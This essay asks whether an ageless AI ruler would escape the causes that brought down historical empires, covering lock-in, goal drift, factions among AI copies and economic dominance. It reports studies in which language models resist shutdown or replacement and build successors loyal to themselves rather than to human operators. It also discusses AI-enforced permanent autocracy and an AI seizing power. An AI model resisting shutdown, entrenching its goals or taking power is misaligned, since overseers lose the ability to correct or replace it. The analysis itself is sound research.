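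Fiscal weakness didn't make the empire's early collapse inevitable. Poland-Lithuania was the other large state in the comparison that collected less than five days' wages per person, and its neighbours had divided up all its territory by 1795, but the Ottoman Empire lasted more than a century longer. Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries in 1826, and his government and its successors took revenue back from the notables. Central revenue in silver rose more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War. The Ottomans remained behind because European revenues were also rising, helped by industrial growth. They also borrowed heavily abroad and stopped paying their debts in 1876. Rivalry among the great powers also helped the empire survive, most clearly in the Crimean War of 1853–56, when Britain and France fought on its side against Russia.

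### Explaining a decline that had not happened yet

Absolute decline, relative decline and transformation need different evidence. Historians can use a state's budget, measured in silver, to tell whether it was collecting less than before, but they have to compare it with a rival's budget to tell whether the state was falling behind. Neither budget can show whether a change in who governs is decay. The decline thesis treated all three as one process that began with the death of Süleyman.

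Dating the decline from 1566 led historians to the wrong causes. Lewis blamed sultans who had grown up in confinement, but the first three sultans after Süleyman had all governed provinces before they inherited. The practice of confining princes developed only after 1603, so it can't have caused a decline that began decades earlier. The Portuguese route round Africa doesn't explain such an early decline either, because merchants using the Red Sea still carried about four times as much spice as the Portuguese did in the late sixteenth century.

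It is easy to date Ottoman decline from 1566 by mistake, because the empire did eventually fall and a historian looking back can find some weakness in any decade. If the decline began then, it lasted for more than half of the empire's existence, and a cause that took three and a half centuries to work would explain very little about why the end came in 1922. Dating the loss of military parity to the mid-eighteenth century narrows the question to why Austria and Russia could greatly increase their revenues between 1700 and 1770 while the Ottoman government, which had raised its own in the first half of the century, could not keep them rising.

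## Which causes of decline would an ageless and superhumanly able ruler escape?

If Süleyman I had never aged and kept his throne, the Ottoman Empire would have had no child sultans and none who came to power after decades of confinement. It might still have fallen behind Austria and Russia, because provincial notables kept so much of its revenue. The transfer test for whether a cause of decline would apply to an AI ruler is to ask which facts about human beings or their world the cause depends on, and whether those facts would hold for an AI.

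A human ruler's death is dangerous because he has only one body, and his promises to his supporters end when it fails. An AI ruler with copies on many machines could keep its promises after losing any one machine, so the ruler's death would almost disappear as a cause of decline.

The effect of ageing is harder to judge, because old rulers usually have a failing body, a long tenure and a short planning horizon all at once. An AI ruler wouldn't tire or forget, but its tenure might be very long. Human officials would have the same reason to hide bad news from an AI as from a king, though AI officials with no careers to protect might not. An ageless ruler could still have a short planning horizon if it risked being overthrown. With a 5 per cent risk each year, it could expect only 20 more years in power.

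### The lock-in argument

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that an AI-based government could be very durable. Lock-in means that an important feature of society has become very likely to last for an extremely long time. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such an institution need not be an AI ruler, since it might enforce a constitution written by humans, but much of the reasoning applies to one. They say little about how likely such institutions are.

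They list four reasons why governments have been unstable in the past:

| Source of instability | Examples | Why it might lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their allies conquered the Aztec empire; Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | Ideology shifted after changes of leader in the Soviet Union and communist China | AI systems don't age, and scattered copies would survive accidents and assassinations |
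| Changes that favour new values | Farming favoured hierarchy; printing helped to spread Protestantism | Major inventions would eventually run out, and a dominant power could contain anyone who gained from them before then |
| Internal rebellion | Coups and revolutions | AI soldiers would not join a coup, and rebels without soldiers would be too weak |

Finnveden and colleagues' answer on rebellion matters most for an autocrat, since the people who overthrow autocrats are usually close to them. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and police start them or stand aside, and a ruler could prevent these by replacing soldiers and police with AI systems that shared its goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. To stop ordinary citizens from rebelling, the ruler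 could assign an AI to watch each of them. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power comparable to that of a human brain, and they expected the price to fall.

Agelessness removes only the danger from ageing and death. Foreign intervention remains a danger as long as any foreign power exists, and so do new inventions unless the ruler is already dominant or has nothing left to invent. An AI that ruled one of several comparable states would still face both dangers.

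### Copies and error correction

An AI ruler would also need to protect its memory and goals from damage. Suppose that each copy of a stored number has a 1 per cent chance of corruption and the system uses whichever value most copies agree on. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five copies about once in 100,000. Running each step of a calculation on several machines protects it in the same way. A calculation of *w* steps then takes roughly *w* log *w* steps, which is practical even for very long calculations. A fire or earthquake can destroy a whole data centre, so the ruler would keep copies in distant places and replace any it lost.

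This arithmetic holds only if the sites fail independently, but a war or a computer virus could hit every site in the same week. Error correction also preserves bad judgements as accurately as good ones.

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption are solid. They are less sure that anyone can give AI systems the intended goals (the alignment problem) or keep those goals from drifting as the systems learn. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if no alien civilisation interferes.

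Their argument about resisting enemies assumes the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They also leave aside what would happen if an AI seized power for itself. Such an AI wouldn't need to share human goals, but whenever it built new systems to serve it, it would face the problem of aligning them with its own goals.

### An undying Stalin

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsider had interfered.

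That condition excludes the United States, which had nuclear weapons and a larger economy. The example also assumes that copies of Stalin would have worked together, although the original killed many colleagues he saw as rivals.

A ruler would not need to be perfectly secure from the start. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent rule depends on how fast the risk falls. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each of these periods, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, or about 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of losing power also halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. But it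 would have to keep finding ways to make itself safer, which would probably get harder once it had made the easiest improvements.

### What a thousand years would require

With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the chance of lasting *T* years is e^(−*hT*). We can turn this round to find how small the hazard must be:

| Length of rule | Yearly hazard for an even chance | Yearly hazard for a 90 per cent chance |
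|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 144 | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million |

The ancient empires in Arbesman's study had about a 1 in 220 chance of ending each year, which gives a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. An AI ruler's annual risk would have to be six to seven times lower for an even chance of lasting that long, and more than 6,000 times lower for an even chance of lasting a million years.

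Removing a single danger is not nearly enough to make a state last. If the invented state in the first section had no disputed successions, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand years. If it had no revolts either, its chance would still be only one in 400, because foreign wars alone would almost certainly destroy it within that time.

Sandberg's estimate that dictators would last only four years longer without ageing is consistent with this. If ageless dictators lost power at the rate this implies, about one in 500 would last a century. But his dictators relied on human generals and ministers, who were the main threat to them. The lock-in argument assumes a ruler who neither ages nor needs human generals, so his result is evidence that agelessness alone is not enough, but it does not refute the lock-in argument.

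Over a million years, even very rare dangers matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently destroying human civilisation this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters. But they argue that an AI civilisation would be much safer, since it couldn't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power or stored energy while dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun.

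80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, estimates that there is a less than 1 per cent chance that the next century will produce a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia. It assumes that a dictator who tried to entrench himself with the necessary technology would have a 5 per cent chance of success. Bryan Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Both estimates are guesses, and they combine the chance that such a regime will arise with the chance that it will last.

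### Immortal rivals and changing values

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality leads to neither supremacy nor stable values. He points out that biologists until recently thought of bacteria as immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Undying rulers could compete just as fiercely. Hanson argues that MacAskill needs something like "foom" to get from immortality to a single ruler. In that scenario, one AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson doubts this will happen.

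Hanson notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal, as do those of individual people and even software.

He is clearly right that agelessness doesn't guarantee dominance, but his argument about values is less decisive. A city's values change partly because new people replace the old ones, and software changes largely because programmers rewrite it. An AI ruler could keep an exact copy of its original self and refuse to let anyone alter it. Individual people are a better comparison, because a person's values can change through experience alone, and a ruler has to keep learning to govern.

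### Was Rome's fall a matter of bad decisions?

Perhaps a sufficiently able ruler could deal with all the other dangers by making better decisions. Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improved gradually. In the discussion that followed, one writer wondered why empires and companies had always lost their leads, and admitted that someone reasoning from first principles at the time might have expected Rome never to fall.

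Another writer blamed Rome's bad decisions. Rome often chose its governors for their social status and gave them no training in foreign languages or diplomacy. It also picked local leaders to trade and negotiate with, which turned minor chiefs into kings who could threaten it.

A superhumanly able emperor would have understood his neighbours much better. But choosing governors by rank was a lasting feature of Roman government, so these bad decisions had a structural cause. Subsidising a friendly king may also have been the best choice for an emperor who needed his troops elsewhere, even if the king's successors became dangerous. Heather traces the growth of Rome's neighbours partly to trade and raiding, which no emperor fully controlled. The eastern half of the empire had rulers as weak as Honorius and survived, so bad decisions can hardly be the whole explanation for the fall of the western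 half.

### Mistakes that ability would not prevent

Greater ability would help most with mistakes that a ruler could have avoided using information they already had. Gorbachev never asked economists to explain what was happening to his budget, but an AI ruler could work it out for itself. MacAskill expects advanced AI to greatly reduce such "unforced errors".

Having an able ruler throughout could make a state much more likely to last. Under the invented yearly hazards used earlier for able, ordinary and incapable rulers (0.2, 0.5 and 2 per cent), a state with an equal mix of all three has about one chance in 8,000 of lasting a thousand years, compared with about one in seven under consistently able rule. The evidence from inbred monarchs supports only the part of this gain that comes from avoiding incapable rulers.

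Other mistakes come from missing information. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some things are unpredictable at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty grows exponentially, which is why detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each collision, so measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four collisions (ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3). Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, though nobody knows how much.

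Secrecy is a more ordinary reason an AI ruler could lack information. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* notes that AI systems often lack the data they need, for example about closed states such as North Korea.

The pinball figure comes from *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, which replies that this kind of argument proves too much, since humans can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they make plans that work. People can also control some systems they can't predict. For example, rapid vibration can hold a chaotic double pendulum upright. Governments similarly used granaries to protect people from droughts that nobody could forecast. An AI ruler would still face unpredictable shocks, but good preparation could make them much less likely to be fatal.

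A ruler can also be very capable and have harmful goals. With more skill, Aurangzeb might have taken the hill forts sooner, but he would still have spent decades and a fortune trying to conquer the Deccan. An AI ruler that cared more about a doctrine than its own survival could ruin its state faster than a less capable ruler would. MacAskill points out that power is useful for almost any goal, so most rulers have a reason to protect their position. That makes self-destruction less likely, but it doesn't make the ruler's goals good for its subjects.

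Finally, an AI ruler could still lose a war to an equally able one. MacAskill suggests rival states might avoid war by building AI armies to enforce a treaty between them, provided each side could inspect the other's systems. A balance of power might also last if defence became much easier than attack.

### Losing death as a remedy

Rulers have made many mistakes that nobody could correct until the ruler died. Jiaqing had Heshen arrested within days of Qianlong's death, and the Mughals came to terms with the Marathas in the years after Aurangzeb died. A ruler who never died might persist with a mistake for centuries.

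The same three invented hazards show what is at stake. Suppose that mortal rulers each reign for 20 years and that chance decides which kind comes next, while an undying ruler's quality never changes. Ignoring the danger of the successions themselves, the state's chances are:

| Who rules | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mortal rulers of mixed quality | 43% | 0.02% |
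| One undying able ruler | 82% | 14% |
| One undying ordinary ruler | 61% | 0.7% |
| One undying incapable ruler | 14% | almost none |
| One undying ruler chosen at random | 52% | 5% |

A randomly chosen undying ruler does better on average than a series of mortal ones, because an able ruler who never dies can't be followed by an incapable one. But a state that starts with an incapable undying ruler is far worse off than it would be under mortal ones. For an AI, "incapable" might mean having a harmful goal or a false belief it won't give up. An able ruler may also become unsuited to its position as the world changes, a possibility the table leaves out.

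Finnveden and colleagues suggest substitutes for death. Before an important decision, the government could start up a copy of the AI as it was at the beginning, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton how to interpret the American constitution. The government could also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss their conclusions. It could have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and reset its officials often to a thoroughly tested state.

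Restoring earlier copies of an AI ruler might correct mistakes that build up during a long reign. The Qianlong emperor of 1735, brought back forty years later, might well have refused to let Heshen control access to him. Restoration would do much less to correct a mistake that was there from the beginning, because every restored copy would share it. If five copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of them is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If half of that chance comes from a flaw they all share, the majority is wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, however many copies vote.

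The restored copies also depend on whoever briefs them, and an experienced ruler could leave out the facts that count against it. Finnveden and colleagues propose letting some copies decide what to tell the others, which would make such omissions harder. A government that still feared drift could avoid troubling arguments, or even halt research in philosophy and technology. But a government with rivals would fall behind them if it stopped developing technology for long.

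## Could an AI ruler still suffer from factions and disputed succession?

An AI ruler wouldn't age, but it could become outdated. If a rival built a more capable AI, the ruler would have to upgrade or replace itself, and each new version would have to share the old one's goals. An AI ruler could therefore face a succession with every new version, perhaps more often than a human dynasty does.

### Testing the heir

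An AI ruler could learn much more about its successor than a king could about his heir. A king could watch the boy grow up, but he couldn't know how his heir would behave with an army at his command. Forethought suggests running a new version of the AI through simulated crises and inspecting its internal workings for signs that it is trying to work out whether the crises are real. The ruler could also put many copies through different trials, correct what went wrong, and restore the old version if the new one disappointed.

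Testing is harder when the heir is more capable than its testers, as an upgrade is meant to be. Forethought proposes making each version only slightly more capable than the last, and having several testers with more computing power check its decisions. But smaller steps mean more successions. Suppose each upgrade has a 1 per cent chance of changing the ruler's goals unnoticed. With one upgrade every ten years, the goals have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years (0.99^100). Tests that caught nine in ten of these failures would raise the chance to 90 per cent. If competition then forced the ruler to upgrade every year, the chance would fall back to 37 per cent.

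AI companies already replace their models often, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that measured values shifted between successive releases of GPT, Qwen and Llama. Developers change their training methods on purpose, so these shifts don't show how well they could preserve a model's values if they tried.

### Would the old version step aside?

Kings feared the crown prince because they stood to lose everything to him. An AI ruler might give way more easily, depending on what it regarded as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five language models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their goal, some that they were their preferences, and some that they were a single running process. The statements expressed no wishes of any kind. Hao and Ho then proposed to shut each model down and give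 its work to another system:

| What the model had learned to regard as itself | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47% | 58% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% |

An AI ruler that identified with its preferences might therefore hand over willingly to a faithful heir and resist any other.

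In another scenario, the models had built a more capable successor and could choose how to set it up. Untrained models chose to make it follow the human operator 96 per cent of the time. Models that identified with their goal, their preferences or their model family did so only 41 to 46 per cent of the time, and made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often. This tendency is worrying for a human operator, but in an AI ruler it would help to keep goals steady from one version to the next. The ruler would still have to know how to build a successor that kept its goals. Hao and Ho did not test this; their models only picked options in imagined situations.

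### How copies could become factions

Copies of an AI ruler would start out identical but wouldn't stay that way. Suppose one governs a frontier province and another runs the treasury. After ten years, the first has dealt with raids and the second with deficits, and further training has adapted each to its job. They may disagree about how many troops the frontier needs, as human ministries often do, even if both still want the state to survive.

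Copies that wanted different things would be more dangerous. Forethought points out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Two copies of an ambitious general might both want to be emperor, and only one could be. Copies that cared only about the survival of the empire wouldn't have this problem, but they might come to interpret a complicated goal differently. Forethought therefore leans towards a central authority that interprets the goal for everyone, with several interpreters so that the state doesn't depend on one.

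Groups can also split when their members have nothing to gain by it. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 AI agents from several model families into games that the agents could win only together. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader. Each agent voted and messaged two others in every round, and the group won if one candidate received three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. Agents gained nothing extra from a victory by their own model family.

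The agents split into camps along family lines when they could see one another's families, but their patterns of agreement were almost unrelated to family when they couldn't. When Del Giudice and colleagues gave the agents false labels, the camps followed those labels. Arbitrary colour names also produced camps. Across the cooperative games, groups with visible labels needed 30 per cent more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent.

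Hiding the labels solved the problem, but a government could hardly do that, because a copy has to know whether it is dealing with the treasury or the frontier command. However, the models tested were fairly small and came from different developers, and their factions only voted together. Much more capable copies of a single system might recognize that the labels were irrelevant.

Agents can also organise themselves without being told to. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an investigation by the research group METR into an incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents used a shared message board to take on roles that nobody had designed. Copies with this ability could coordinate a government without much supervision, but they could also form a faction within it.

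### Goals that shift during long tasks

Factions would be less of a threat if every copy reliably kept its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents kept their goals while managing a simulated share portfolio. In one experiment, the agent's goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximise profits for a period to help it do so. The longer it had pursued profits, the less fully it returned to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest tests it kept a few that it should have sold.

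Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were mainly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, most agents drifted much less. An AI ruler could make the same mistake on a larger scale, for example if it built an army for one war and then kept looking for others.

Newer models drift less, but they can pick up drift from a predecessor. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with models released in 2025. These showed almost no drift over 30 rounds, even when investors and others sent messages pressing them to change course. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. In a longer test that involved a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten rounds. Most of the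 others invested new money correctly but kept the wrong shares they had inherited.

This progress is encouraging for a much more capable ruler. But the simulations lasted only tens of rounds, and the agents took their goals from written instructions they could see throughout. An AI ruler might have acquired its goals in training, which Arike and colleagues did not test. Rare failures also matter more the longer a ruler lasts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered.

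It can also be hard to tell when a goal has drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted way to distinguish drift from sensible adaptation to new information. A disputed succession among AI systems could start this way, if two versions each sincerely claimed to serve the original goal and believed the other had abandoned it.

### Traits that pass through training data

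A new version of the AI ruler would probably learn partly from material the old one had produced, and it might learn more than anyone intended. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the cat.

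Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same original model, trained only on numbers produced by the previous generation. The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The next generation did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, while the original model never did. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lines of descent for how much usable data their teachers produced, so the lines were not a random sample.

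A harmful trait could survive in the same way, and an ordinary test might miss it. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the teacher's influence.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on, and it usually weakened when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. But Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that traits could pass between models of different designs. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that traits pass much less strongly between different models than within the same model. A line of AI rulers all derived from one original model would therefore be especially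 exposed to this effect.

But inherited traits don't usually grow stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, and repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones. The traits mostly persisted or faded. They reliably grew only when the same model was repeatedly trained to prefer its own recent answers, and the growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original model.

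Engineers may also be able to find a trait that nobody suspected. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compared how several datasets from one teacher model changed a student model. The hidden trait appeared with every dataset, while other changes varied, so the researchers could identify it and suppress it with little loss of performance. They tested this on animal preferences, which are much simpler than a ruler's goals.

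### Resets, votes and snapshots

Roe and colleagues' results support the regular resets that Forethought proposes for AI officials, but the officials lose what they have learned at each reset. Suppose a copy needs a month to master its post and has a 0.1 per cent chance of drifting in any month. With a reset every year, it spends 8 per cent of its time relearning the job, and about 0.6 per cent of copies have drifted at any moment. With a reset every ten years, it spends less than 1 per cent of its time relearning the job, but about 6 per cent of copies have drifted.

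Good records would shorten the relearning, but they could also bring back the drift. Menon and colleagues' agents picked up drift from a predecessor's record, and the liking for owls survived ten fresh starts because each generation learned from the last. Less experienced copies supervising the others could block a catastrophic decision, but they might also block a good one because they hadn't yet learned the reasons for it.

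Factions would make majority votes less reliable. If nine copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority is wrong about once in 1,100 votes. If they vote as three independent blocs of three, each as likely to be wrong as a single copy, the majority is wrong about once in 36.

A snapshot, meaning an unaltered copy of the ruler's original self, could drift too if it had to learn a great deal before judging a question. It would also give rebels a ready replacement, as the confined Ottoman princes did, because anyone who gained control of it could start it and present it as the rightful ruler. The state would need to securely control who could start a snapshot and have a settled rule about which version's orders counted.

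These methods might well eliminate factions. No king could return his generals to the state they were in when he appointed them, or test a minister in a thousand simulated crises. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. But no one has yet shown how to keep goals fixed in a system that keeps learning, and the results of the experiments on current models may not hold for much more capable ones.

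### A human who rules by means of AI

A human ruler with AI soldiers and officials would have much less to fear from a mutiny, but relatives and courtiers would still wonder who would succeed the ruler. Instead of winning over officers, a plotter would only need to gain control of whatever authorised orders to the machines. If the machines obeyed whoever held the office, a successful plotter would get the whole army at once. If they obeyed one named person, nobody could command them after that person died, unless the ruler had already chosen an heir, who could then become a rival.

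AI forces could make succession safer by enforcing a succession rule that everyone knew in advance. Courtiers would have less reason to prepare for a fight, and an impatient heir would find it harder to seize the throne early. But this would only work if the ruler couldn't change the rule on a whim, and few autocrats would accept that limit.

Policy could still change with the person in charge. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is difficult partly because a state's intentions can change when new people take over or when the same people change their minds, perhaps because they have gained so much power. A cautious ruler's promises might therefore offer little assurance about an heir who would inherit the same machines and need no general's consent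 to use them.

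## Which impersonal forces would still act on an AI ruler?

An AI ruler that had solved its problems of succession and faction would still have to pay for its state. If it ruled one state among several, it would also face differential growth and diffusion, and would have to keep up with its neighbours. Both forces depend on having rivals, so a singleton would escape them for as long as it remained one.

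### How quickly AI leads erode today

AI companies already compete, and the speed at which rivals catch up gives some idea of how fast AI techniques spread. This is easiest to measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes these models' scores on a common index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

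Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking and other cyber skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

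The true lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, though poor hosting of the open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Falling prices help rivals too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score and 4.7-fold two years later. It also varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of about 3-fold and 25-fold a year on two mathematics tests. Meanwhile, staying in front keeps getting more expensive. The AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion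 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Hardware spreads less easily than methods. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

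These figures may overstate how quickly an AI ruler would lose its lead. AI companies sell access to their models and reveal some of their methods, whereas a ruler could give up the income from sales and keep its best systems secret. A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles once a year, a rival four months behind has about four-fifths of the leader's capability. If AI begins to improve itself and capability doubles every month, the same rival has one-sixteenth.

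### Could a lead become permanent?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that fast enough growth could make an economic lead permanent. When two countries both grow by 3 per cent a year, the ratio between their economies never changes. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do all work, because a country could then invest its output in making more workers. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy:

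*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40, and *k* is 0.0005:

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% a year |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% a year |
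| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% a year |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% a year |

The formula reaches infinity a few months later, which no real economy could do, but by then the leader has left everyone else behind.

The rest of the world counts as one economy because its countries can trade with one another. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half, as industrialisation once greatly raised Britain's share. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

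Davidson is least sure that a leading country could stop its rivals from copying it. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and their systems would show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so most of the new machines would be too. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban profitable sales and accept slower growth for a time. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

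An AI ruler could make that effort more easily than an elected government, since it wouldn't need the consent of exporters or voters. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* says leaks would be much rarer once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no human would know the secrets. But rivals could still take apart a captured chip or robot. A ruler that cut off trade would also have to make everything itself, and Davidson points out that no country can yet make advanced chips alone without a huge short-term loss of productivity.

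Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower to find out when a lead lasts. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI, while imitation narrows both gaps. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* its advantage in how widely it uses AI, each measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. If neither side is short of hardware and the initial head start is over, then:

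d*x*/d*t* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

The two λs are negative if the gaps tend to close by themselves. β measures how much use improves quality, and ρ how much quality encourages use. When both λs are negative, a lead fades if βρ is smaller than λ₁λ₂ and grows if it is larger. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead eventually halves about every seven years. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead eventually doubles about every seven years.

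Sytsma ran the full model, which includes hardware and investment, thousands of times with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 20 per cent of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 96 per cent of those runs, λ₁ was positive, meaning better AI directly sped up its own improvement.

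These percentages are not forecasts, because most of the growing leads follow from the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. Sytsma drew values evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so λ₁ was positive in about five-eighths of runs, and in this model a positive λ₁ is enough to make a lead grow. When a lead grew but stayed below hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. The condition for a lasting lead is more informative, because it shows that feedback between use and quality can outpace imitation even if AI doesn't improve itself. Sytsma also found that followers had a much better chance of preventing dominance if they acted while the gap was small.

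Rivals could also join forces. A state with 40 per cent of the world's power can beat three rivals with 20 per cent each, one at a time, but it will struggle against all three together. Capable AI rulers should foresee one of them becoming dominant and ally against it, unless it grows too fast for them to respond. Such alliances might keep the world divided among several AI rulers for a long time, each still at risk from shifts in relative power.

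A singleton would still have to prevent powerful techniques from spreading among its subjects. If the price of a given capability fell by a factor of five each year, a system that cost $1 billion to run would cost $320,000 five years later. Rebels might then be able to afford the capability that had made the ruler supreme. The ruler could keep improving its own systems or control who owned powerful computers, but both would cost money.

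### A budget of energy, computing and enforcement

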